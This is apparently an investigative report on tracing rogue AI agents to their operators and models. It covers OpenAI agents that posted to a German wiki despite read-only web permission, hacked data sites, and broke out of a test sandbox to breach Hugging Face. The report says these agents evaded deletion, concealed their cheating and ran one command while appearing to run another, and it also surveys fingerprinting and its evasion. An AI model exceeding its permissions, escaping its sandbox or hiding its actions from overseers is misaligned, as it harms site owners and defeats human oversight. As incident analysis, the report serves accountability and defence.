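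*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied agents that the researchers ran on Moltbook themselves, so they knew exactly how the agents worked. A timer woke each agent every 20 minutes. When a session hit a server limit, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. They disturbed the agents' rhythm only to keep the experiment running. Agents like these, with every prompt and restart recorded, could supply the known answers that Li's test lacks.

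Regular timing is better evidence if there are enough posts. With only five posts, an account that posts at random will score below 0.5 about 20% of the time. But a week of posts exactly on the half-hour, day and night, shows automation about as convincingly as Rathbun's 59 hours without a break.

An agent can post automatically without choosing its own words. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could order an agent to promote a cryptocurrency every four hours and never intervene again, and the agent would count as autonomous under Li's test. So would a script that posts human-written text on a timer.

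### From a rhythm to a name

Thousands of agents can share one timer setting, so a coefficient of variation (CoV) cannot identify an owner. Timing is more useful for linking accounts to each other. Li found four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, nearly a third of those collected in the first part of the study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all of their activity fell on 5 February.

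Li attributes the four accounts to a single human controller. This is plausible, but separate bots that all watched for new posts would also comment within seconds of each other. Li also found that the comments were more varied than usual, which Li counts as evidence against a single operator. Even if the accounts shared an operator, their timing would not identify that person. An investigator would have to return to the owner claims, and then to whatever information X and Moltbook had about the account holders.

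### Moltbook under Meta

In February Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test designed to admit AI agents and keep humans out. It addresses the complaint that anyone could pose as an agent, though a person could presumably get a chatbot to pass it.

Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Part of the appeal was that Moltbook linked agents to their owners. In an internal message quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*, Meta executive Vishal Shah described a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

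The rules on responsibility changed within days. The January terms made agents "responsible for the content they post" and left their owners to monitor and manage them. The new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today. Moltbook also cancelled all existing API keys and required human verification before issuing new ones, according to an X post quoted on the blog mjtsai.

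In a copy of Moltbook's instructions on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for OpenClaw, owners verify an email address before posting the claim tweet. The address gives an investigator with a subpoena one more lead, but an owner who wants to stay hidden can open a new email account as easily as a new X account.

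## OpenAI's agents on public wikis: how volunteers traced them to the company

In May and June 2026, a large group of AI agents filled DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, with messages to each other. The site was 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Unlike Moltbook's agents, which came with owner accounts, these had only names they chose themselves. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) concluded from public records that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. However, some of the clues the researchers used would have proved very little alone.

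### How the volunteers found the wiki

After the Hugging Face breach in July, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, went looking for other agents that had left traces online. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked the language model Kimi K3 what kinds of website an agent with restricted access might still be able to write to. Its list included early wikis, and in late August the search led them to DseWiki.

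The wiki was an unusually good source of evidence. It keeps old versions of most pages, so the researchers could rebuild much of what a moderator had deleted, and it publishes its visitors' IP addresses. The researchers collected about 18,000 posts, most of them from DseWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 different names on the posts.

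Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI had given the agents a timed research exercise as part of training or testing. An agent received a series of questions, usually five, about public statistics. In one example, it had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then as little as 65 seconds for each later question. The agents had permission to read the web but not to write to it.

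They got around that limit, and on 24 May they began posting lists of useful links on DseWiki. A moderator cleaned up some of these posts on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, asking each other for answers and pooling what they found. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name started with ZZZ. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a flurry on 1 and 2 July.

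### What the posts proved

About half the agents used names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article that broke the story. The names alone are weak evidence, because anyone can type "OpenAI" into a name field, and models from other developers have sometimes called themselves ChatGPT. These agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators, so at least some of their names were false.

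One reason to trust the names is that the agents were writing for each other on a site that almost nobody read. Somebody who wanted to frame OpenAI would presumably have picked a busier site.

The shared tasks are much better evidence, but they mainly suggest that one organisation was running most of the agents. Agents that belonged to thousands of unrelated people would be unlikely to face the same questions under the same tight time limits. The tasks barely help to show which organisation it was, because any AI company could set an exercise like this, and a public test with fixed questions could even have several users at once.

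The researchers also told Reuters that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. This is weak evidence too. Many other companies use Azure, and the agents also connected through Amazon's cloud, DigitalOcean and the anonymity network Tor, so an address might show only which relay an agent had picked.

An investigator could have been fairly sure from the posts alone that one organisation was putting AI agents through an exercise. OpenAI would have been the leading candidate, mostly because of the names.

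### Visits from OpenAI's addresses

On 21 June, IP addresses that the researchers associate with OpenAI visited the wiki for the first time. The next day, the agents' activity collapsed.

The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. If their activity was equally likely to end on any day of that month, the chance that it would end on the day of the visit or the day after by coincidence would be 2 in 30, or about 7%. If OpenAI ran the agents and its staff had just discovered the wiki, the chance might be 70%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 10 (0.70 / 0.067), which is moderately strong evidence.

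A ratio of 10 is probably somewhat too high. The 70% is a guess, and the researchers might have been just as impressed if the agents had stopped three days after the visit. The surge in posts from 16 June could also have caused the visit and the collapse separately, by drawing attention to the wiki and by prompting whoever ran the agents to shut them down. The agents may also have stopped because the exercise had finished.

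On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki. That day accounts for 30% of the activity that the researchers attribute to individuals at OpenAI. The agents had been inactive for four days, and the volunteers did not discover the wiki until two months later, so no news story could have led these visitors to an abandoned German website. Somebody at OpenAI had very likely found out about the wiki and shared the link, though the 33 addresses may not belong to 33 different people.

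This is strong evidence that people at OpenAI knew about the wiki, but only moderate evidence that OpenAI ran the agents, because its staff would also have visited the site if the moderator had complained to OpenAI about accounts using its name. The strength of the evidence from both sets of visits also depends on how accurately the researchers matched addresses to OpenAI.

The clues are much stronger together because no alternative easily explains all of them. Another company's agents might have called themselves OpenAI's by mistake, but then the visits and the sudden collapse would be an odd coincidence. A prank could explain the names, and even the visits if somebody reported it, but the prankster would have needed many agents and an elaborate timed exercise for a website without readers. Before OpenAI said anything, the public evidence probably justified more than 90% confidence that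 the agents were OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's confirmation

The Reuters article added evidence that didn't depend on the wiki. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Readers could not check this because the article didn't name either person.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the "wiki incident". This is the best evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, because the company has logs that no outsider can see and had little to gain by falsely admitting that it had lost control of its agents. A denial would have been much weaker evidence, as it was when it came from MJ Rathbun's operator.

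OpenAI confirmed that its agents were on the wiki, but not that the visitors of 21 June had discovered them or that anyone had shut them down. According to CTech, the company did not immediately explain what it had known about the agents' behaviour or why it had waited. Its general admission also does not show that each of the 18,000 posts came from its agents.

### Other sites and weaker links

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and phrases that the wiki agents reused. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek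 on the open web* (2026).

Some of the traces were in unlikely places. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a find by the researcher Kenneth DeGraff at Vanderbilt University. The university's public visitor statistics showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page, and these requests contained the agents' queries for FBI crime data and somebody's access key.

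Most of these finds only link agents to other agents. Axios reports that volunteers could read the posts on most of the new sites but couldn't tell which company was behind them, and that nobody had independently confirmed many of the finds. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Matching phrases also became weaker evidence once the data was public, because anyone could copy them. A post that the site itself dated before 4 September is more reliable evidence. The volunteers were at least naming a company, which could check its own logs and respond, rather than a private individual, as online crowds often do.

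On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the results of its own search. It found unapproved edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) points out that the foundation only "believes" the agents were OpenAI's.

Wikimedia had also focused its search on agents operated by OpenAI. An investigator who looks for one company's agents may attribute ambiguous traces to that company, and will probably miss agents run by anyone else. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some agents "likely operated by OpenAI" had used the tool to take notes about their tasks. These notes would be useful evidence if the tasks matched those on DseWiki.

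### Linking the urlquery.net records

Urlquery.net is a security service that opens any web address a user submits and records what happens. Many of its reports are public. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found tens of thousands of scans on the site that agents had apparently requested to get around limits on their web access. Their study, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, was led by the AI research group Transluce.

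In three cases, agents that had failed to get data by ordinary means tried to hack the site that held it. Cable and colleagues linked two of these attempts to the DseWiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They were less sure about some of the other activity.

| Date | What the agents were after | How firmly Cable and colleagues link it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Theme-park and Thai government statistics | Weaker evidence of agents, and less confidence that they were the same ones |
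| 6 March 2026 | Thai drug-enforcement statistics | Firmer evidence of an agent, using a technique that thousands of later scans share |
| Mid-April to 22 June | Many of the data sources that the wiki agents used | Same technique throughout, and a collapse on the same day as the wiki |
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library (attempted hack) | No direct link to the DseWiki agents |
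| 28 May | Data USA, a public statistics site (attempted hack) | Direct link |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (attempted hack) | Direct link |

A shared target is weak evidence if it is popular, since many people and programs look up public statistics. It is stronger evidence when the request is unusual and the dates match. In the Australian case, an agent asked on a wiki page from 21 June for exact prescription figures from the same institute, broken down by local area. The attempted hack took place on 20 and 21 June.

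Shared tactics have a similar weakness as evidence, because two agents built on the same model might find the same workaround even if different customers were running them. The collapse in activity by both sets of agents on 22 June is harder to explain that way. It suggests that one decision, or the end of one exercise, stopped them both.

The New Mexico attempt also fell within the weeks when agents were using the wiki. But many unrelated agents could have been active over a month, so without a closer match the dates are weak evidence that the attempt was OpenAI's. Cable and colleagues were right not to attribute it to OpenAI just because the other two were.

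On the day Cable and colleagues published their findings, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. They think this probably overlaps with the attempt they found. If so, the company's statement supports their firmest link but leaves the early activity as uncertain as before. Similar scans continued until at least 16 September, long after the wiki agents had stopped, and it is unclear who was behind them.

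The study found no sign that any of the three attempts had succeeded, but it could not rule out success because urlquery.net also allows private scans and the agents may have used other services.

### Forty-eight hours with public data

A team at the company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours over one weekend testing how much an outsider could learn about the activity. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) uses only public data, including the saved wiki pages, urlquery.net's reports and copies of requests in a web archive.

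They found that agents had reached pre-production systems, the unfinished versions of websites that organisations use for testing. One belonged to the Australian institute and returned data, although as far as the team knows all of it was already public. They also found agents probing other sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Mayo Clinic. For many of these probes, the team found evidence of an attempt but not of success.

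The team started from reports of rogue OpenAI agents, so its findings add to the list of what the agents did but are not an independent test of who ran them.

Public records were also least complete on the most serious question, whether the agents had obtained sensitive data. The team could not rule it out, because some of the agents' methods left records that it could not open or that no longer existed. The Australian government and OpenAI would have to check their own logs to find out.

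### Hugging Face: where two inquiries met

Hugging Face had far better records of its July intrusion than the volunteers had of the wiki, but it still could not name an operator. The intrusion was attributed when Hugging Face's findings were combined with those of a separate inquiry at OpenAI.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the breach became public, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led OpenAI's staff to an account on an outside storage service, where its agents had been leaving files that included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials replaced.

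Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had found that the intruder had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

The shared credentials alone would not have proved that the two companies were investigating the same incident, because agents had picked up some Hugging Face credentials from public web pages, where an unrelated thief could also have found them. OpenAI's report therefore says only that the match made this "possible".

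The server name is also ambiguous. Hugging Face could have taken it to mean that the intruder came from OpenAI, or that the intruder had broken into OpenAI as well. The storage account is stronger evidence, because two unrelated intruders are very unlikely to have used the same account on the same outside service to hold the same stolen credentials within the same few days. OpenAI also had internal records of its agents using the account.

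OpenAI could see its agents misbehaving but did not realise that they were the intruder in the news until it compared findings with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the breach to the police, who might eventually have followed the server name to OpenAI. That would have taken longer than the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the two companies matching their findings.

OpenAI then let outside researchers see records that no volunteer could have obtained. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an internal message board. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

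Investigators need to check even these records against each other. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents put considerable effort into making their cheating look legitimate or erasing evidence of it, and eventually found a way to appear to run one command while running another. An investigator who relied on the agents' command history would therefore have been wrong about some of what they did.

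Von Arx and colleagues think the wiki agents were probably a separate group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although both groups had the same operator and shared some tactics. The wiki agents had a research task and some web access from the start, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test and had to break out of an isolated system. OpenAI also says the two incidents were unrelated.

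### Which people were responsible

OpenAI has identified the models in the Hugging Face attack as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It has not publicly named anyone responsible for running or supervising them.

OpenAI's technical report describes several missed chances. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet see the significance of the agents' activity.

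The on-call staff may have followed someone else's bad procedure, and the people who set up the test may never have heard about the alert. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". His statement makes a deliberate order unlikely, but it doesn't rule out negligence.

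The METR review could do little to answer this question because it concentrated on about a week around the breach and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. Redwood Research says it took no payment for the work. However, in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford argues that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal adds that groups such as METR depend on AI companies for future access, so they have to consider how hard to push.

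Less is public about the people behind the wiki incident. The IP address logs suggest that someone at OpenAI had found the wiki by 21 June, while Reuters' sources said in September that officials had learned of it "weeks ago". Both could be true, since the June visitors might have been researchers who ran the exercise and told nobody senior. An IP address can be traced to a company's network, but it doesn't show which employee was using it.

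Four people also told Reuters that staff who wanted a wider investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Internal emails could show who was right, but an investigator would probably need the help of a court or a legislature to obtain them.

### What critics wanted OpenAI to disclose

The volunteers had to work from visitor logs partly because no US law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the wiki. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover these events. He wants lawmakers to extend them so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company causes it.

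Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the report, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the wiki incident immediately and should report future ones faster and in more detail. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

OpenAI said the industry had no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways, and it promised to publish its own framework. This position has some merit, because companies will see a lot of minor misbehaviour in testing, and a public notice for each case would make the serious ones harder to notice. But these agents had spent weeks writing on other people's websites, so they had already affected outsiders, who could not have known whom to ask about it.

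European law is stricter. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious ones within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when. If the incident counts as serious, and if the 15 days began when OpenAI's addresses first appeared in the wiki's logs, the deadline was 6 July, almost two months before the volunteers published on 4 September.

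A report to a regulator also does not by itself help the owners of the affected sites. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts DseWiki and five of the other wikis. He told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not been in touch, and that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents.

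## Browser and network fingerprints: identifying the tool and the model

The volunteers got edits, times and IP addresses from DseWiki's public logs. A site owner who prepares can record far more about a visiting agent, and several research groups have used such records to identify the tool and the language model driving it. An investigator can use these methods to find out which company to ask, but not to identify the operator directly.

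### What a website can record

A browser begins an encrypted connection with a handshake, in which it lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference. Each request then carries headers, short lines that describe the browser, the user's language and the thing requested. An agent can give a false browser name in its headers, but other headers may contradict it. The site also has the time of every request. A tracking script on its pages can report each click, scroll, mouse movement and key press.

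A fingerprint is a pattern in these records that distinguishes one tool, model or user from others. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected all of these records with a system called MARK. Browser Use, an open-source tool that lets a language model control a browser, sent impossible combinations of headers in 89% of its requests. For example, headers might indicate both that a request is for an image inside a page and that no page requested it.

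Other patterns reflect the computer rather than the agent. The six agents in the study fell into two groups by the order in which they listed encryption methods, but their shared browser engine sets that order based on whether the computer has special hardware for one of the methods. An agent could therefore switch groups if its operator changed computers.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found a similar problem with browser settings such as screen size, fonts and time zone. They watched seven browsing agents book flights, shop and post on a forum on a test website. Three agents looked identical on the same Mac because they reported its settings. Skyvern, another open-source agent, overrode some settings and reported New York time on a Mac set to Los Angeles time. An investigator who trusted the time zone would have looked for the operator on the wrong coast.

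The agents' typing revealed much more. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern fills in most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters, about 10 milliseconds apart. The 56 students who did the same tasks typed far more slowly and irregularly than any agent.

### From a trace to a verdict

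A trace is a timed list of the events in one visit. Traces vary in length, so researchers first turn each one into a fixed set of numbers, called features. Suppose a visit consists of a click at 2.0 seconds, key presses at 2.3 and 2.4 seconds, and a scroll at 6.4 seconds. One feature is the mean gap between events. The gaps here are 0.3, 0.1 and 4.0 seconds, so the mean is about 1.5 seconds. Another feature is the share of events that are key presses, which is half. MARK calculates 188 features.

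The researchers then train a classifier on traces from known sources. MARK's classifier consists of 200 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the mean gap is over a second or whether text appeared without any key presses, to predict which agent produced the trace. The classifier combines the trees' votes to identify the agent.

The researchers test the classifier on traces it has not seen. They usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of traces attributed to an agent that came from that agent. Recall is the share of the agent's traces that the classifier correctly attributes to it.

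F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 75 traces from one model. The classifier attributes 80 traces to that model, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/75 = 0.80, and its F1 is about 0.77. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the models.

### MARK's perfect score

Kang and colleagues ran six agents through seven test pages, 30 times per agent. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used their makers' models. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all used GPT-5.4-mini, so a classifier that could tell those three apart was detecting the tool rather than the model. Thirty people visited the same pages, and three conventional web crawlers each visited the site 30 times. In each round, the classifier was trained on 29 visits from each source and then predicted the source of each remaining visit.

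| Records used | Features | Average F1 for agents and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 9 | 0.79 |
| Handshake | 36 | 0.64 |
| Headers | 35 | 0.70 |
| Clicks, keys, scrolls and mouse movements | 108 | 1.00 |
| All of these | 188 | 1.00 |

These averages exclude the crawlers, which are so easy to recognise that including them raises the handshake score to 0.74 and the header score to 0.79. The crawlers also ignored the tracking script, so the 100% result covers only the six agents and the humans. Gemini scored zero on handshakes and headers because its connections looked almost the same as Claude's and ChatGPT's. Only mouse movements and key presses reliably separated the three.

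A classifier that misidentified an agent 9.5% of the time would still classify all 30 visits correctly about once in 20 attempts, so a perfect score on 30 visits per agent does not rule out an error rate that high. The human visitors all used a laptop belonging to the researchers, which protected their privacy, but the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. Kang and colleagues checked for this by removing features that might identify the source computer. The handshake and header scores fell by three to five points, but the score for clicks and keys stayed perfect.

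MARK's F1 was already above 60% after three requests, mostly because of handshakes and headers, since the agent had not yet done much on the page.

A tracking script can record an agent's clicks only if the agent loads the page. Moltbook's agents posted by sending requests directly to its server, so a script on the site would have recorded nothing about them. Moltbook could have recorded their handshakes and headers, but these are weaker evidence than clicks.

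### Recognising the model from its clicks

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the language model itself. They gave 14 models the same harness, Midscene.js, and had them answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script recorded their actions. The most useful of the classifier's 41 features described timing, such as how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied.

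The paper's headline F1 of 96% is the best score for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The macro F1 for all 14 models ranged from 73% to 79% across the four sets of tasks. Guessing would score about 7%, so the traces clearly contain information about the model, but an investigator should expect the classifier to be wrong fairly often.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran six of the models in a second harness, Browser Use. A classifier trained on traces from one harness and tested on the other did about as well as guessing, scoring between 0.10 and 0.21 when guessing would score about 0.17. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Midscene.js shows the model only screenshots, while Browser Use also gives it the text of the page, so the same model has different information and different ways to act. An investigator therefore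 needs reference traces from the operator's harness, which the operator may have modified if it is open source.

The researchers also left each model out of the training data in turn, to test whether the classifier could flag that model's traces as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random trace from an unknown model scores higher for unfamiliarity than a random trace from a known one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored only 0.38 on one shopping task. The classifier tended to rate its traces as more familiar than those of models in the training data, and would probably have attributed them to one of those models.

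### Asking the agent questions

A website can also ask its visitors which model they are, but the answers are poor evidence. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each. Only 8% of the answers named the exact model, and Claude Sonnet 5 identified itself as GPT-5 all ten times.

CAPTA presents multiple-choice questions about preferences as a CAPTCHA that the agent must pass to continue. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20 trials and GPT-5.6-Luna chose blue in all 20. Before using a question, the site asks each candidate model the question about 50 times to estimate how often it picks each option. After the agent answers, the site multiplies the probabilities of its answers under each model and chooses the model with the highest product. Suppose model A gives the agent's two answers 90% and 60% of the time, and model B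 gives them 20% and 30% of the time. The products are 0.54 and 0.06, which favours model A by nine to one.

CAPTA identified the 25 models with 99.0% accuracy after ten questions. Yan and colleagues also tried seven of the models in each of four real agents, including OpenClaw, the harness behind MJ Rathbun. Using the same reference data for all four agents, CAPTA averaged 94.1% accuracy with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. A change of harness therefore affects CAPTA much less than it affects click analysis, probably because the model's choice reaches the website almost directly. The harness still has some effect. With ten answers, CAPTA recognised Claude Sonnet 5 only 67% of the time in OpenClaw, which warns its model not to trust outside content.

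*CAPTA* cites two related systems that help customers check whether a vendor is secretly serving them a different model from the one it advertises. AgentProv compares the pattern of an agent's tool calls with what the advertised model would produce. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes LIDAR, which gives a coding agent three small tasks in two versions each. In one version the first test run fails with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent tries again or investigates. It identified 24 models with 91% to 99% accuracy, depending on the harness, using separate reference data for each harness. When the test included models missing from the reference data, balanced accuracy, which gives known and unknown models equal weight, was about 80%. LIDAR is of little use to a victim because the investigator has to set the agent's tasks and see everything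 it does.

A victim who expects an attack can build a decoy that helps identify the agent's model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up fake services that offered valuable credentials to intruding agents. To get them, an agent had to name its model and write a plausible record of the change it wanted to make. If the name was missing or obviously false, a classifier compared the wording of the record with samples from known models. The combined method identified 15 models with about 90% accuracy. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the names became useless, but the wording of the records still helped identify the model.

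Pasquini and colleagues identified the harness from its behavior, picking the right one out of four in 92% of runs. Hermes Agent, for instance, hides the middle of anything that looks like a secret key before the model reads it. If an intruder tries to log in with a key whose middle is missing, that is evidence that it is running Hermes Agent. Some harnesses also cut off slow commands after a fixed time, which a decoy can measure by not responding.

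### Why laboratory scores are too optimistic

Identifying a model is easier in an experiment with 14 or 25 candidates than on a public website. On the Wikipedia questions, Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier had a macro F1 of about 0.97 with two candidate models, but 0.78 with 14. A public website might see hundreds of combinations of model, version and harness, and some of them will be missing from any reference collection.

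The experiments also used similar numbers of traces from each candidate, which real traffic won't provide. Suppose a classifier recognises a model in 96% of its traces and wrongly attributes 0.3% of other traces to it. About 96% of the matches will be correct if the model produces one trace in 14, but only about 24% if it produces one in 1,000.

Fixed tasks also make classification easier. Four of MARK's six agents skipped the last test page on every visit, and the classifier could use the list of visited pages as a clue. That clue would be useless on another website. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on one site and tested on the other, macro F1 fell to between 0.26 and 0.30. Changing the task on the same site reduced it to between 0.41 and 0.56, although training on a mixture of tasks mostly prevented that drop.

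New releases make reference data obsolete. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the same agents, and they expect it to perform worse as agents change. CAPTA is cheap to update, at roughly $5 to $17 for each new model, and it is better than click analysis at detecting unknown models. With 20 known models and five unknown ones, it rejected 90% of the unknown models and correctly identified 95% of the known ones. But nobody outside a company can collect reference answers from a model it has not released.

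An operator can also deliberately change the agent's behaviour. Adding random delays between actions sharply reduced the scores of Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier, and so did instructing the agent to browse in a set order. In a test with four models, the instruction cut the macro F1 from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining the classifier on agents given the same instruction raised it to 0.96, so the models still differed in detectable ways. But an investigator may not know which instruction or delay the operator used, and a slow connection could also alter the timing.

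### Measuring the gap between a model and a person

Information theory gives a way to measure how far even a perfect model match falls short of identifying the operator. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates, so picking one out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits:

- one of 14 models: log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits
- one of 8 billion people: log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 33 bits

If everyone on Earth ran one agent and the 14 models were equally popular, a correct match would still leave about 570 million people, or about 29 bits of identifying information to find. The real pool is much smaller, but even among 300,000 people who run OpenClaw, the same match would leave about 21,000.

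An uncertain match provides less information. If a classifier is right 79% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 13 models, its result provides about 2.3 bits on average. A match also provides less information the more popular the model is. It gives only one bit if half of all agents use the model, and about ten bits if one in a thousand does.

Asking more questions about the model cannot identify the operator. By CAPTA's measure, an average question supplies about 1.8 of the 2.8 bits needed to tell seven models apart. Ten such questions do not supply 18 bits about the operator, because they all concern which model is answering. Once the investigator is certain which of 25 models it is, the questions have supplied 4.6 bits and further questions add nothing. Identifying the tool adds information only if it was not already predictable from the model. Anthropic's browser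 agent normally runs a Claude model, so recognising both gives little more information than recognising the agent alone.

Browser settings that are poor evidence of the tool may be more useful for identifying the person who deployed it. In the FP-Agent study, 56 students used their own computers and produced 57 different browser fingerprints, although the most common one accounted for an eighth of the visits, so several students probably shared it. If an agent runs on its operator's laptop, a website might use the fingerprint to link it to other accounts used on the same machine. This won't work for an agent that runs on the vendor's servers, such as ChatGPT Agent, because thousands of customers may use the computer that produced the fingerprint.

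### Choosing which vendor to ask

A model match helps most when the investigator does not know where to start. During the July intrusion, a match with GPT-5.6 Sol would have given Hugging Face a reason to contact OpenAI immediately. But the intruders also used an unreleased OpenAI model, and fingerprinting could at best have labeled that part of the activity "unknown".

MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several vendors. If GitHub had recorded enough about the session in which the agent published its attack, a fingerprint match could have shown which vendor held the relevant prompts. That vendor would still have needed something to search for in its logs.

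Some agents reach their model through an intermediary company. One of Pasquini and colleagues' agents reported that it was using Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many vendors. Anthropic's records for such an agent might show OpenRouter as the customer, and the investigator would then have to ask OpenRouter who sent the request. If the fingerprint matches an open-weight model, there may be no vendor to ask, though many people rent these models from hosting companies that keep their own records.

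The match also helps check suspects. Suppose platform records have narrowed the suspects to 20 accounts, and the investigator knows one of them runs the matched model. If that model is one of 14 equally popular ones and the classifier is right 79% of the time, the match raises the chance that this account is responsible from 5% to about 37%. If half of all agents use the model, the chance rises only to about 9%.

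## Writing style and personal details: identifying the human author

Recognising an agent's model still leaves thousands of possible operators, but the operator may also have left text they wrote themselves. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, published an unsigned message and a persona file. Stylometry tries to identify an author from measurable writing habits. Newer methods use language models to match people by the facts they reveal about themselves, and are probably a greater threat to an operator's anonymity.

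### How stylometry works

An investigator collects writing by each candidate author and counts features that people rarely think about, such as function words ("the", "of", "but"), punctuation and short sequences of characters. The investigator then counts the same features in the disputed text and looks for the closest match. The most useful features depend little on the topic, because two strangers who both write about astronomy will share a lot of vocabulary.

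Some of these habits are choices between near-synonyms. In a blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", which people use in different proportions. Suppose that, where either word would do, candidate A writes "since" 30% of the time and candidate B 70%. If the disputed text contains ten of these words and seven are "since", the likelihood ratio in favour of B over A is

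(0.7⁷ × 0.3³) / (0.3⁷ × 0.7³) = (0.7 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 30

This is strong evidence for B over A, but a short post might not contain either word, and somebody else may have written the text.

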